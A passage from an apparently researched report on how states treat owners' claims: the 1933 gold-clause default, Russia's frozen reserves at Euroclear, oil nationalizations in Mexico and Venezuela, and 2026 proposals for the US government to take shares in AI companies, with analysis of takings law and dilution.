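They suggest that lenders excused the default because the Depression had forced it, or that many did not realize they had lost anything. The fall in prices since 1918 also gave lenders less reason to resent the default, and most were Americans who could no longer switch to gold. The Congressional Research Service's *Has the U.S. Government Ever “Defaulted”?* likewise finds no discernible effect on the Treasury's ability to borrow, though it accepts that holders received less than they had expected.

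### Russia's reserves at Euroclear

A central bank keeps foreign reserves to support its currency and pay for imports in a crisis. Russia kept a large part of its reserves in securities and deposits in countries that opposed its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Within days of the invasion, those countries banned transactions with the reserves. *Immobilised Russian assets*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the total as about €260 billion, more than two-thirds of it in the EU.

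Most of the European part is at Euroclear, a depository in Brussels that holds securities for banks and governments and passes on the payments from them. Russia's central bank had bought bonds through it. As the bonds matured, the issuers repaid Euroclear, which could not pass the money on, so cash built up in its accounts. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) lists €202 billion of sanctioned Russian assets on a balance sheet of €241 billion. Some of those assets belong to Russian holders other than the central bank.

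Euroclear invests the cash, and its annual interest income rose from €0.8 billion in 2022 to €6.9 billion in 2024, then fell to €5 billion in 2025 as interest rates came down, according to Interfax (2026), a Russian news agency. Euroclear earned another €3.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов* (Мамаев, 2026), a Russian state media report based on Euroclear's accounts. The total since the freeze is almost €21 billion, and the European Commission has received about €8 billion of it for Ukraine.

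The EU began to claim the income from Russia's frozen assets only in February 2024, and Belgium taxes what is left. Based on figures in Belga's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark*, about 66% of the income in the first quarter of 2026 went to the EU, 24% to Belgian taxes and 6% to Euroclear. Costs took most of the rest.

### From a freeze to an indefinite freeze

Freezing property stops the owner from using it, while confiscation transfers ownership. Under international law, a state may suspend some of its obligations to a country that has broken the law, to make that country comply, but it should do so in a way that it can later reverse. A freeze is much easier to reverse than a confiscation. International law also strongly protects a foreign central bank's property from seizure by courts.

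The EU took the interest on Russia's frozen reserves but does not consider this confiscation. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) states that the cash accumulating at depositories does not belong to Russia's central bank. Russia owns only a claim on the depository, and the EU says its measures leave ownership of that claim unchanged. A saver might still count this as a loss, because even if Euroclear released the whole principal tomorrow, Russia would have lost several years' return on it. The income so far equals about a tenth of the frozen sum.

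The main European decisions so far are these:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | The EU bans transactions with the reserves, subject to renewal every six months |
| February 2024 | Depositories must set aside the extraordinary income |
| May 2024 | Most of the income after tax and costs goes to Ukraine |
| June 2024 | EU members join the rest of the G7 in agreeing to lend Ukraine about $50 billion, repaid from future income |
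| 12 December 2025 | The EU bans all transfers of the reserves, with no fixed end date |
| 19 December 2025 | EU leaders drop a plan to lend Ukraine the cash and agree to borrow €90 billion instead |

Until the regulation of 12 December, every member state had to agree to each renewal of the freeze, so a single government could have released the money by refusing. The new ban needed only a qualified majority and stays in force even if the other sanctions lapse, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The EU used Article 122 of its treaty, which covers economic emergencies, and argued that money returned to Russia would pay for more war and sabotage and so damage Europe's economy.

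The ban ends when Russia stops its war, pays Ukraine enough to rebuild without harm to the EU's finances, and no longer poses a serious risk to Europe's economy. In early 2025 the World Bank and its partners estimated the cost of reconstruction at $524 billion, about twice the sum frozen in the EU. Russia might therefore have to pay out more than it got back. The regulation calls the ban "temporary, reversible and under periodic review", but under these conditions the claim may never again be worth much to Russia.

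Some lawyers think the EU exceeded its powers. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is foreign policy, which requires unanimous agreement among member states. It adds that this legal weakness could make it harder to use the frozen assets as security for the €90 billion loan. In *Article 122 TFEU* (2025), Kreilinger calls the method a legal workaround and expects legal challenges.

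### Whether to take the principal

The plan that EU leaders dropped stopped just short of confiscation. Euroclear would have lent the cash to the EU, which would have lent it to Ukraine, and Ukraine would have repaid it only after receiving reparations from Russia. Russia would have kept its claim on Euroclear, but the money behind the claim would have been spent. The Kyiv Independent's *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets moving closer to financial lifeline for Ukraine* reported that the loan would have covered two-thirds of Ukraine's needs for two years, and that Ukraine would otherwise run out of cash by mid-2026.

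Supporters of using the principal argue that Russia owes Ukraine more than the frozen sum and that European taxpayers should not pay in Russia's place. Russia has also seized the property of European companies. Opponents reply that the money gives Russia a reason to negotiate only while Russia might get it back. They also worry that other central banks would move their reserves out of Europe.

Belgium had the most to lose because, if a court or a peace treaty later required Euroclear to repay Russia, the depository would owe about €200 billion that it no longer had, and the Belgian government might have to rescue it. Prime Minister Bart De Wever opposed the plan, and Euroclear's chief executive welcomed the joint loan that replaced it, according to Belga's *Interest income on frozen Russian assets at Euroclear falls*. Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in a Moscow court on the day the EU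 adopted the indefinite freeze.

By September 2026 the Commission had revived the idea and was working on new ways to seize the assets, including a separate entity that would take about €200 billion out of Belgium's control, according to The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Member states had not agreed by early December. Фенин's *Вести счеты* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reported that the Dutch foreign ministry admitted there had been no progress and that Belgium was still resisting.

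Evidence that other states moved their reserves is mixed. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold each year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their average in the previous decade. This may reflect a fear of sanctions, because foreign governments cannot freeze gold stored at home, but central banks also buy gold to protect against inflation. The euro's share of world currency reserves stayed near 20%. Central banks that wanted to move out of euros had few alternatives, since the issuers of the dollar, the pound, the yen and the Swiss franc had also frozen Russian reserves.

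### What the courts protected

American bondholders in 1933 were in a similar position because their government had banned the obvious alternative to its bonds. The small loss of credit in both cases is therefore weak evidence that lenders approved, or that they would stay calm if they had somewhere else to put their money. Foreign governments could also reason that the freeze did not threaten them because they would never invade a neighbor.

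The United States and the EU both left the face value of the claims alone, but Congress changed the dollar's value in gold and the EU delayed Russia's access to its money. Lawmakers who change the surrounding rules can leave a court with little to enforce. Perry won his constitutional argument but received nothing. The EU regulation still lets Russia challenge the legality of the freeze in court, but it forbids anyone in the EU to pay Russia's claims over the freeze or to enforce any judgment or arbitration award Russia wins over it.

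Courts probably helped Russia more than they helped Perry, even before they had ruled on anything. Belgium resisted the loan largely because a later judgment might force it to repay the money, and its resistance helped keep the principal in place. No member of Perry's government had a similar reason to resist, because none would have had to pay if the Treasury broke its promise.

This protection depends on governments expecting to obey rulings they dislike and still wanting other people's money. Euroclear makes its money by holding securities for clients who could leave, and the US Treasury had a large deficit to finance in 1933. Neither case shows whether courts could protect claims against a government that no longer needs its lenders.

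## Oil nationalizations from Mexico to Venezuela

The governments that dealt with Perry and with Russia's central bank still wanted to borrow. Foreign oil companies have often faced a government that needed them badly at the start and much less later. A government with oil but little capital and few engineers has to invite a company in. Once the company has drilled the wells and laid the pipelines, it can't move them. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon called this shift the obsolescing bargain.

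### How the bargain wears out

Before drilling, nobody knows how much oil a field holds, and an oil company could still choose to drill in another country. Suppose the company expects to spend $1 billion on a field that will bring in $200 million a year, after running costs, for twenty years. If it could earn 10% elsewhere, the project is worthwhile only if it keeps at least $117 million a year. The government can therefore take at most $83 million a year in tax.

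Once the field is running, the company has spent the billion. It can shut the wells and leave with nothing, or keep pumping for any income above its running costs. The government can raise its tax from $83 million to almost $200 million without reducing this field's output. Meanwhile, local engineers are learning to operate the field, and once they can run it without the company, the government can take it over entirely.

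A government may still hold back from nationalizing an oil company because it wants the company to develop the next field. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1994) models agreements enforced only by the prospect of future investment. In the model, the company invests too little at first and more over time, and under some conditions investment approaches the level it would reach if courts could enforce the contract. The company's expected future returns fall as the host country's share grows.

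The timing of payments to the host government explains this result. A payment promised for year five gives the government a reason not to seize the company's assets in years one to four, but that reason disappears once the payment is made. So the company starts small, pays the host little and promises more later. As the larger payments approach, the government has more to lose, and the company can safely install more equipment that the government could seize. In terms of the calculation for England, the company keeps T, the value of what the ruler could seize, below the future benefits the ruler would lose by seizing it.

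A rising tax on an old oil field is therefore not always a broken promise, because both sides may have expected it from the start. But Thomas and Worrall assume that the host government continues to want investment. If the government expects no more investment, or no longer needs it, even a small project is unsafe.

### Mexico in 1938

Mexico produced about a quarter of the world's oil in 1921. By 1937 its output had fallen by three quarters, and the companies were putting their new money into Venezuela, so they had little future investment left to offer Mexico. Mexico's 1917 constitution had also declared that oil underground belonged to the nation.

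The seizure grew out of a strike. A labor board awarded the oil workers a large pay rise, the Supreme Court upheld the award, and the companies refused to comply. On 18 March 1938 President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated them. The largest was El Águila, which Royal Dutch Shell controlled. The companies organized a boycott of Mexican oil and withheld equipment. Mexico sold oil to Germany and Italy instead. Output fell by nearly a fifth that year, but Mexican workers kept the fields going.

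The companies valued their losses at about $450 million, including oil they had not yet pumped. The American firm Sinclair settled separately in 1940 for $8.5 million. In November 1941, when the United States wanted Mexico as an ally, the two governments each agreed to appoint an expert to value the other American properties. The experts set the figure at $24 million, or about $29 million with interest, and Mexico had paid it by 1947. As part of the wider agreement, the United States offered Mexico credits and bought its silver.

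Shell's company held out until 1947, when it settled for $81 million. Interest raised the total to $130 million, paid in fifteen yearly installments ending in 1962. Discounted at 5% to the day of the seizure, those payments were worth about $57 million.

The companies settled for about a quarter of what they had claimed, before interest. They had every reason to inflate the claim, so the low fraction doesn't prove they did badly. The economic historian Noel Maurer argued in 2011 that Mexico paid them more than the market value of their property, because they had maneuvered a reluctant Roosevelt into supporting them. Mexico wanted money and goodwill from the United States, a powerful neighbor that World War II had made willing to bargain.

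### Venezuela since 2007

Venezuela nationalized its oil industry in 1976 but wanted foreign companies back in the early 1990s. The heavy crude of its Orinoco Belt was expensive to extract, and the government offered favorable legal and tax terms. ConocoPhillips (2026) wrote in a letter to members of Congress that it had relied on those terms when it helped build three projects.

Oil sold for less than $20 a barrel for much of the 1990s and for around $70 by the middle of 2007. From 2004, Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, raised royalties and taxes on foreign oil companies and forced them to renegotiate their contracts. In 2007 he demanded majority control of their projects for the state oil company, PDVSA. Chevron accepted a minority share and still operates in Venezuela. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused, lost their projects and went to arbitration.

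Exxon claimed $14.7 billion, and a tribunal awarded it $1.6 billion in 2014, according to UNCTAD's *Mobil and others v. Venezuela*. ExxonMobil's *Petition to Enforce ICSID Arbitration Award Pursuant to 22 U.S.C. § 1650a* (2023) states that a review committee annulled $1.41 billion of the award in 2017, that Venezuela paid about $260 million to settle the rest, and that a new tribunal awarded $985 million plus interest for the annulled part in 2023. A US court confirmed that sum in 2025.

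Even if Venezuela pays the $985 million, Exxon cannot keep most of it, because the company had already received $907.5 million through a separate contract case in 2011 and has to return any overlap. Bloomberg Tax's *Exxon Awarded $77 Million in $1.4 Billion Venezuela Claim* (2023) puts the remainder at $77 million, though interest since 2007 may add to it.

ConocoPhillips was awarded much more but collected less. *Note 9—Contingencies and Commitments* in its 2025 accounts lists an $8.5 billion award against Venezuela and awards of about $2 billion and $33 million against PDVSA. ConocoPhillips had received $794 million by the end of 2025. The company says Venezuela owes it about $12 billion, including interest.

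| Holder | Claimed | Awarded or agreed, before interest | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign companies in Mexico | about $450 million | about $114 million | about $168 million with interest, by 1962 |
| ExxonMobil in Venezuela | $14.7 billion | $1.17 billion | about $1.17 billion, including some interest |
| ConocoPhillips in Venezuela | about $30 billion | about $10.5 billion | $0.79 billion |

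Exxon did better partly because it moved early. A New York court froze about $300 million of PDVSA's money at Exxon's request, and PDVSA could still afford to pay in 2011. By the time ConocoPhillips won its main awards, Venezuela's economy had collapsed. In 2018 ConocoPhillips pursued PDVSA's terminals and oil stocks in the Caribbean. PDVSA agreed to pay the $2 billion award in installments, then defaulted. Argus' *ConocoPhillips steps up global push to collect PdV debt* describes this campaign, which extended to the Netherlands and the United States.

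### The fight over Citgo

PDVSA's most valuable foreign property is Citgo, an American refining company. The first creditor to establish a claim to it was Crystallex, a Canadian mining firm that had won $1.2 billion in arbitration after losing a Venezuelan gold project. In 2018 a US court accepted that PDVSA was the Venezuelan state's "alter ego", so the state's creditors could take PDVSA's shares in Citgo's parent company. Other creditors then made claims, and the court organized an auction of the shares.

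Amber Energy, an affiliate of the investment firm Elliott, won the forced sale of Citgo with a bid of $5.9 billion. In January 2026, *Paul Singer's Elliott positioned to win Venezuela's forced sale of Citgo Petroleum* (Blum 2026) described Amber as poised to complete the purchase. But in October an appeals court was still hearing arguments that the sale should be thrown out because of an appearance of bias. The judges seemed skeptical, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale*.

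On 30 November the mining company Gold Reserve, which also holds an award, asked the court to cancel the sale and reopen the bidding. It cited Citgo's recovery and a bid of $12.13 billion (Mann, 2026, *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction*).

Even the higher sum would not pay every creditor. The oil and gold nationalizations of 2007 to 2012 led to more than $20 billion in awards, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's memorandum *What Remains of Venezuela’s Bilateral Investment Treaty Network* (2026). Holders of nearly $3 billion of defaulted PDVSA bonds also have a claim on a controlling stake in Citgo's holding company. In October, another appeals court rejected Venezuela's attempt to void those bonds (Varela, *Tribunal de apelaciones de EEUU confirma la validez de los bonos PDVSA*).

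Venezuela needs foreign investors again. After American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, an interim government rewrote the petroleum law to offer private companies more control and different tax terms. Exxon's chief executive called the country "uninvestable" that month, but in November the company signed a preliminary agreement to look for opportunities there (NPR, *Oil giant ExxonMobil left Venezuela years ago. Now it's considering a return*, 2026). ConocoPhillips said it wanted its money before it would drill. The Italian company Eni signed a new deal in September that improved its chances of recovering more than $2.3 billion (Offshore Engineer, *Eni's Venezuela Expansion Opens Path to Recover $2.3B Debt*, 2026).

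A company with something new to offer may therefore collect an old debt that it did not recover through years of litigation. But Venezuela has welcomed investors before and then changed its terms, and nothing in the new law prevents it from doing so again.

### How often governments expropriated

The political scientist Stephen Kobrin built the standard count of expropriations in developing countries. He treated all forced sales in one industry, one country and one year as a single act, so the seizure of one mine counts the same as the seizure of twenty. The count includes 598 acts in 79 countries between 1960 and 1985. Acts peaked in the mid-1970s, with more than 80 in 1975, and only about a dozen occurred between 1981 and 1992.

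Takings became more common again from the mid-1990s, though they stayed well below their 1970s level. Mining and oil companies were the most exposed, and takings tended to happen when mineral prices were high.

These counts don't give the yearly risk to a single investment, because they leave out how many firms kept their property. The acts were also concentrated among a few governments. Of the more than 300 that held power in those countries, 28 carried out 62% of the acts up to 1985.

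Several explanations for the fall in nationalizations after 1980 are plausible. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Iraq, Iran and Venezuela had already taken their main oil fields, so there was less left to take. Governments had learned to collect most of the profit by taxing companies, without running the business themselves. The debt crisis that began in 1982 left many of them desperate for foreign money, and the oil price roughly halved in 1986. Investment treaties probably explain little of the fall, since most of them date from the 1990s.

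Political stability is another possible explanation, but Minor, in *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, repeated an earlier study and came to doubt that instability led to expropriation. He thought economic performance explained it better. Data for 1971 to 2006 also show that governments in financial crisis expropriated less. Together with the later revival of expropriation, this suggests that governments stopped because they needed investors and had little to gain from seizing property, and that many had not come to respect foreign property for its own sake.

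Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied oil nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006 in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*. Governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak, as measured by the level of democracy and the limits on a leader's power. The same economists explain on VoxEU that this pattern also appears within a single country over time, so it does not arise only because oil states tend to have weak institutions.

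In their model, nationalization wastes some of the oil's value, but governments nationalize anyway when prices are high enough. A boom raises the value of what a government can seize today. If the government expects prices to fall again, the boom raises the value of the company's future help by much less.

All countries face the same world oil price, however, so the evidence on how prices affect nationalization comes from a few booms. The largest came in the 1970s, when many newly independent states were taking control of foreign companies for other reasons too. Mexico nationalized its oil in 1938 without a price boom.

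### Treaties, arbitration and insurance

Most investment treaties allow a state to take a foreign investor's property only for a public purpose, without discrimination, through a fair procedure and in return for prompt payment of its market value. An investor who gets less can take the state to arbitration, often at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Every member country must enforce an ICSID award as if its own courts had made it, whereas courts have some grounds for refusing to enforce other arbitration awards.

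Venezuela left ICSID in 2012, but the cases investors had already filed continued. Cleary Gottlieb places Venezuela among the countries that most often leave awards unpaid. Arbitrators can't enforce their awards themselves, so an investor with an unpaid award has to find the state's property in a country whose courts will order its sale. Citgo was useful to creditors because Venezuela couldn't stop an American court from selling it.

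The US government could delay creditors, though, because a sale of Citgo needed its permission under US sanctions. It protected Citgo from creditors for years while it supported Venezuela's opposition. In January 2026 it also placed Venezuelan oil revenue in accounts that creditors cannot seize. The government wanted the money for its own plans in Venezuela, so American companies that had won judgments in US courts had to wait.

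An investor can also buy political risk insurance, which pays out after an expropriation. The insurer then takes over the claim and tries to recover the money from the state. Insurers that belong to governments or to the World Bank have an advantage, because few poor countries want to quarrel with them. The World Bank's insurer paid its first claim in 2000, $15 million to Enron over an Indonesian power project, and Indonesia reimbursed the insurer.

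*When Governments Break Contracts* (Wellhausen 2012) argues that firms react mainly when a government mistreats companies from their own country. On this view, a government with investors of many nationalities can break contracts with one group without losing the others, so investors can't rely on the threat of leaving together to protect them.

Foreign courts, insurers and the threat of withdrawal help owners only while the government taking their property depends on somebody it does not control. Mexico wanted American credit, and Venezuela had a refining business in the United States. If the US government took an AI company, American shareholders could not use an investment treaty against it. Foreign shareholders might be able to, but they would struggle to find a court willing and able to sell American state property.

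### What a court ruling did in the North Sea

A state's own courts can provide some of this protection if the government obeys them. The economists Fioretti and Iaria studied oil fields in the North Sea, where Norway and Britain worked with many of the same companies under similar tax systems. Both governments had changed the terms of existing licenses. In 1972, for example, Norway raised royalties to 8–16% and refused to exempt older licenses.

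After Phillips Petroleum sued, Norway's Supreme Court ruled in December 1985 that the government could not change existing licenses on its own, because the constitution forbids retroactive laws. Britain's Parliament could still rewrite British licenses.

The study looks at enhanced oil recovery, which mostly means injecting chemicals into aging fields to extract the remaining oil. A company can't get its investment back by moving the equipment elsewhere, and it takes about ten years to recover its costs. Geology determines which fields are suitable, and about 35% of the active fields were suitable. Fioretti and Iaria compared companies with similar holdings but different shares of suitable fields on the Norwegian side.

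After the ruling, companies with a share 10 percentage points larger were 3.5 percentage points more likely to adopt the technique, which nearly doubled their adoption rate. Their production rose by 38%. Other firms did not lose output, so the gain did not simply come from rivals.

Norway also eased its oil taxes after prices collapsed in 1986, which could explain part of the increase. But a general tax cut should also have raised production in unsuitable Norwegian fields, where it stayed flat. The result is good evidence that companies hold back long-lasting investments when they distrust the state, even in a rich democracy.

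Political risk depends heavily on how long an investment takes to pay for itself. Argentina has a poor record of keeping contracts, yet its shale industry has boomed. Shale wells need less money and repay it in about two years, so investors can recover their costs before the government has much time to change the terms.

### Data centers, chips and model weights

An AI company's property is more varied than an oil company's. It includes data centers, the chips inside them, and model weights, which are the numbers a trained AI system runs on.

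| Asset | Can the owner move it? | What a state needs after seizing it |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power connection | No | Chips and people to run the site |
| Chips | Yes, if the state lets them leave | Spare parts, software and newer chips within a few years |
| Model weights | Yes, by copying a file | Chips to run them and a way to improve them |
| Staff | They can leave, if the state lets them | Their willingness to work |

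The building is the part of a data center most like an oil well, since it cannot be moved and takes years to replace. The chips inside account for much of the cost, and they lose value faster than a good oil field. A small country that seized a foreign company's data center would soon need new chips, and suppliers might refuse to sell them. A small country hosting a data center therefore resembles the host country in Thomas and Worrall's model, which does not seize the investor's assets because it wants the investor to keep investing.

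Model weights are harder to compare with oil. Even a very large model's weights fit on a few hard drives, and an owner with another copy elsewhere can delete the one in a threatened data center if it acts in time. If a state copies the weights, the owner keeps its own version but loses its monopoly on the model, which may be most of what the shareholders were counting on.

Eaton and Gersovitz, whose work on debt came up in the English case, made a similar argument about foreign investment in 1984. If a company can withdraw something intangible, such as managerial skill, a host country that seizes its other assets loses output. The company can then invest safely as long as that loss outweighs the value of those assets.

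This protection is much weaker against an AI company's home government. The company's headquarters and most of its staff are already in the country, and the government can forbid the export of chips and weights. It may also be the government that would otherwise defend the company against foreign seizures. Staff could refuse to work for new owners, as foreign oil technicians have done, and for now a state would struggle to improve a frontier model without them. If AI systems learned to run the data centers and develop their own successors, the state could seize the company and lose very little when the staff left.

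The oil record also suggests that the risk of nationalization would be greatest when AI profits were highest, because a government would then have the most to gain by taking the company and might no longer need its owners to build anything else. Plans for sharing AI wealth are meant to pay out in those same years.

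## Proposals for the US government to take shares in AI companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill that would transfer half of every large American AI company to the federal government without payment. President Donald Trump was already discussing smaller, voluntary stakes, and in July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested 5% from each leading company. American shareholders could not turn to foreign courts as the oil companies did. They would have to rely on American law, and so would the public once the government held shares on its behalf.

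### Half, a small stake or 5%

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centers, the computing equipment for them or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held 50% of every class of its stock, even if its charter forbade this. The bill offers no compensation. A company that later issued more shares, including to its own employees, would have to give the Treasury an equal number. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), the definition would cover Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX. Companies like these would have 90 days to separate their AI businesses from the rest, and the Treasury would take shares only in the AI part.

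A seven-person commission would vote the government's shares and elect as many directors as those shares allowed. These directors could put worker welfare, public safety and other listed goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and expects it to pay more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America.

The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee with Sanders as its only sponsor, according to the tracking service BillTrack50. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Voters seem more supportive, since 69% of respondents in a July 2026 poll backed a 50% transfer. Most Americans own little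 or no stock in these companies, so they would expect to gain more than they lost.

Trump has talked about the government taking shares in AI companies but has not published a plan. He said the public "essentially becomes a partner" with the companies, and the stakes under discussion were between 1% and 5% (Axios' *Trump* (2026)). He wanted the companies to agree voluntarily, though he said that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on the economics (Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026)). As of 6 June, there was no legal mechanism for taking the stakes (Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026)). His administration had already taken stakes in other companies, including 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said in December 2025 that the government's shares carried no votes (Bloomberg's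 *Hassett Likens US Company Stakes to Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2025)).

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 and later reportedly offered the US government a 5% stake in the company. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). The government would pay nothing and would hold the shares through a new public fund. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary, and it was unclear from reports whether the shares would carry voting rights. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part, although Anthropic has separately suggested a national fund. No agreement appears to have followed by early December 2026.

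### What a new issue costs a shareholder

Suppose a company has 100 million shares and an investor owns 10 million of them, or 10%. If the company issues another 100 million shares to the Treasury, the investor's 10 million shares become 5% of the total. To give the Treasury a 5% stake instead, the company has to issue about 5.26 million shares, because 5.26 is 5% of 105.26. The investor's stake then falls to 9.5%. In general, someone who owns a fraction f of a company keeps f(1 − s) after the government takes a fraction s through a new issue. The company receives no money for the new shares, so each old share loses a fraction s of its value.

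A one-off cash tax could take the same amount today but have very different effects later. The table uses the example of a 10% holding in a company worth $100 billion. In the rows with a cash tax, the company borrows to pay it, and the figures ignore interest.

| Policy | Holding today | If the business grows to $1,000 billion | If it shrinks to $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $10 billion | $100 billion | $4 billion |
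| 5% in new shares | $9.5 billion | $95 billion | $3.8 billion |
| $5 billion in cash | $9.5 billion | $99.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 50% in new shares | $5 billion | $50 billion | $2 billion |
| $50 billion in cash | $5 billion | $95 billion | nothing |

After a cash tax, shareholders keep all later growth. A tax in shares also takes a fraction of that growth, so if AI companies become enormously valuable, it costs owners far more and brings in far more for the public. If the companies shrink, the government shares the loss. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses and the government would not, but the fund would lose as much as all the private shareholders together, even though the Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares.

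The rule on later share issues would make what Sanders calls a "one-time" tax a recurring one for any company that raises money by selling shares. If a company sold $100 million of new shares to investors, it would also have to give the Treasury new shares worth $100 million. The existing owners would bear that cost. Half of it would fall on the Treasury's earlier stake, so the private owners would lose $50 million. They would gain only if the company turned the $100 million into something worth more than $200 million. A company could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting its profits, but AI developers have relied heavily on selling shares and on paying their staff in them.

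The 5% idea has no such rule, but a later government could ask for another 5%. If the government took another 5% every year for ten years, the investor's 10% stake would shrink to about 6%.

### Tax or taking

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which normally means its market value. Paying market value for the shares in Sanders's fund would cost about $7 trillion, as much as the fund would hold. However, Congress does not have to compensate anyone for a tax, and the bill describes the transfer as an excise tax on AI activity.

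*Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that seizing shares is a taking of private property even if the government calls it a tax. Otherwise, the post argues, the government could take over a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights. The post also argues that taking half of something is still a taking. It cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking when a landlord had to give up a small part of a roof for a cable company's equipment. It also notes that Sanders openly wants control of the companies, and control is a central part of ownership.

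The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, whose work the bill is modeled on, expected this challenge. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, they cite *Leonard v. Earle*, a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax payable in oyster shells. They argue that neither the thing taxed nor the payment has to be money. They think the harder question is whether the government can set the amount owed in something other than money, as it would by demanding 50% of the shares.

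Other scholarship partly supports the opponents. Kades (2002), in *Drawing the Line Between Taxes and Takings*, finds a distinction in a 1998 Supreme Court case between a general duty to pay money, which is a tax, and a demand for a specific, irreplaceable asset, which is a taking. Suggs (2022), in *What's in a Name?*, sees little fundamental difference between the power to tax and the power to take property, and concludes that some so-called taxes may be takings.

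According to Glogower (2024), a measure is more likely to count as a taking if it singles out a particular owner, demands a particular piece of property, or assigns the proceeds to a particular public purpose. The bill looks like a tax on the first test, because it applies to every company above the revenue threshold, but like a taking on the second, because each company has to hand over shares in itself. The third test could go either way, because Congress could spend the annual payout on almost anything that raises living standards, but the shares themselves go into a special fund with its own goals.

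The shares would also give the government half the votes in each company, whereas oyster shells gave Maryland no say in how packers ran their businesses. A court could reasonably treat the shells as a form of payment and the votes as a seizure of control. The 50% plan in its present form therefore seems more likely than not to lose in court, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on a tax like this one.

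The bill faces a separate constitutional problem. Congress has to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would make little sense for a tax on AI companies because most of them are in a few states. Excise taxes are exempt from this rule. *Consumption Taxes and the Constitution* (2026) suggests that a Supreme Court decision may have ruled out annual taxes on wealth while leaving Congress much freer to impose excises. Sanders's lawyers would therefore have to persuade a court that the bill taxes the business of AI rather than the ownership of AI companies.

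Shareholders who won in court might still be disappointed, because the court would also decide how much they had lost. This happened to holders of American gold bonds in 1935.

### Agreements under pressure

Owners have much weaker grounds to sue when their company agrees to hand over shares. The Volokh Conspiracy post says that obtaining stakes through regulatory pressure or subsidies is less obviously unconstitutional than Sanders's plan, but still open to other legal objections. In Intel's case, the government turned grants for building chip factories into shares.

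The AI companies also need things from the government. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* links the offer to the delay. Bearer-Friend and Polcz note that government directives forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline. If OpenAI expected such delays to cost it more than the stake's value of $42.6 billion, giving the stake away would be a good bargain even if nobody had asked for it.

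When officials demand property in return for a building permit, the Supreme Court requires the demand to relate to the harm the building would cause and to be roughly proportional to it. It is unclear whether courts would apply the same rule to shares that an AI company gave up for a license or a contract. A company that volunteered the shares would also struggle to show that the government had demanded them.

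Emergency laws give the president less power over shares than over what a company does. The Defense Production Act, which the government threatened to use against Anthropic, covers a company's orders and supplies but not its shares. Congress let the act's original power to requisition property expire in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, because Congress had not authorized it. But a government can still greatly reduce a company's profits without taking any shares, by deciding whom the company serves and when it may release a model.

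Giving the US government 5% of OpenAI might make the remaining shares safer, much as sharing profits with politicians protected some investors in Mexico before 1929. The government would lose money on its shares if it harmed the company, and Axios notes that it would have a financial interest in decisions about restricting OpenAI's models. That protection would weaken if the government could run the company without its owners.

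### Investment and relocation

Opponents of the bill say it would discourage the people who build AI companies. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that government directors would create perverse incentives and slow innovation. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone 1000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill overrides company charters and shareholders' wishes. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect companies to move abroad. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, called the proposal a "stupidity tax" (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He also warned against voluntary stakes because he thought nationalization would bring companies and the government too close together (Miami Herald).

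To prevent companies from leaving, the bill would treat a company that moved its headquarters abroad as American if its former shareholders still owned more than half of it, or if people in the United States still ran it and it had significant business there. A company with substantial operations in its new country could avoid this rule, and founders could start new companies abroad.

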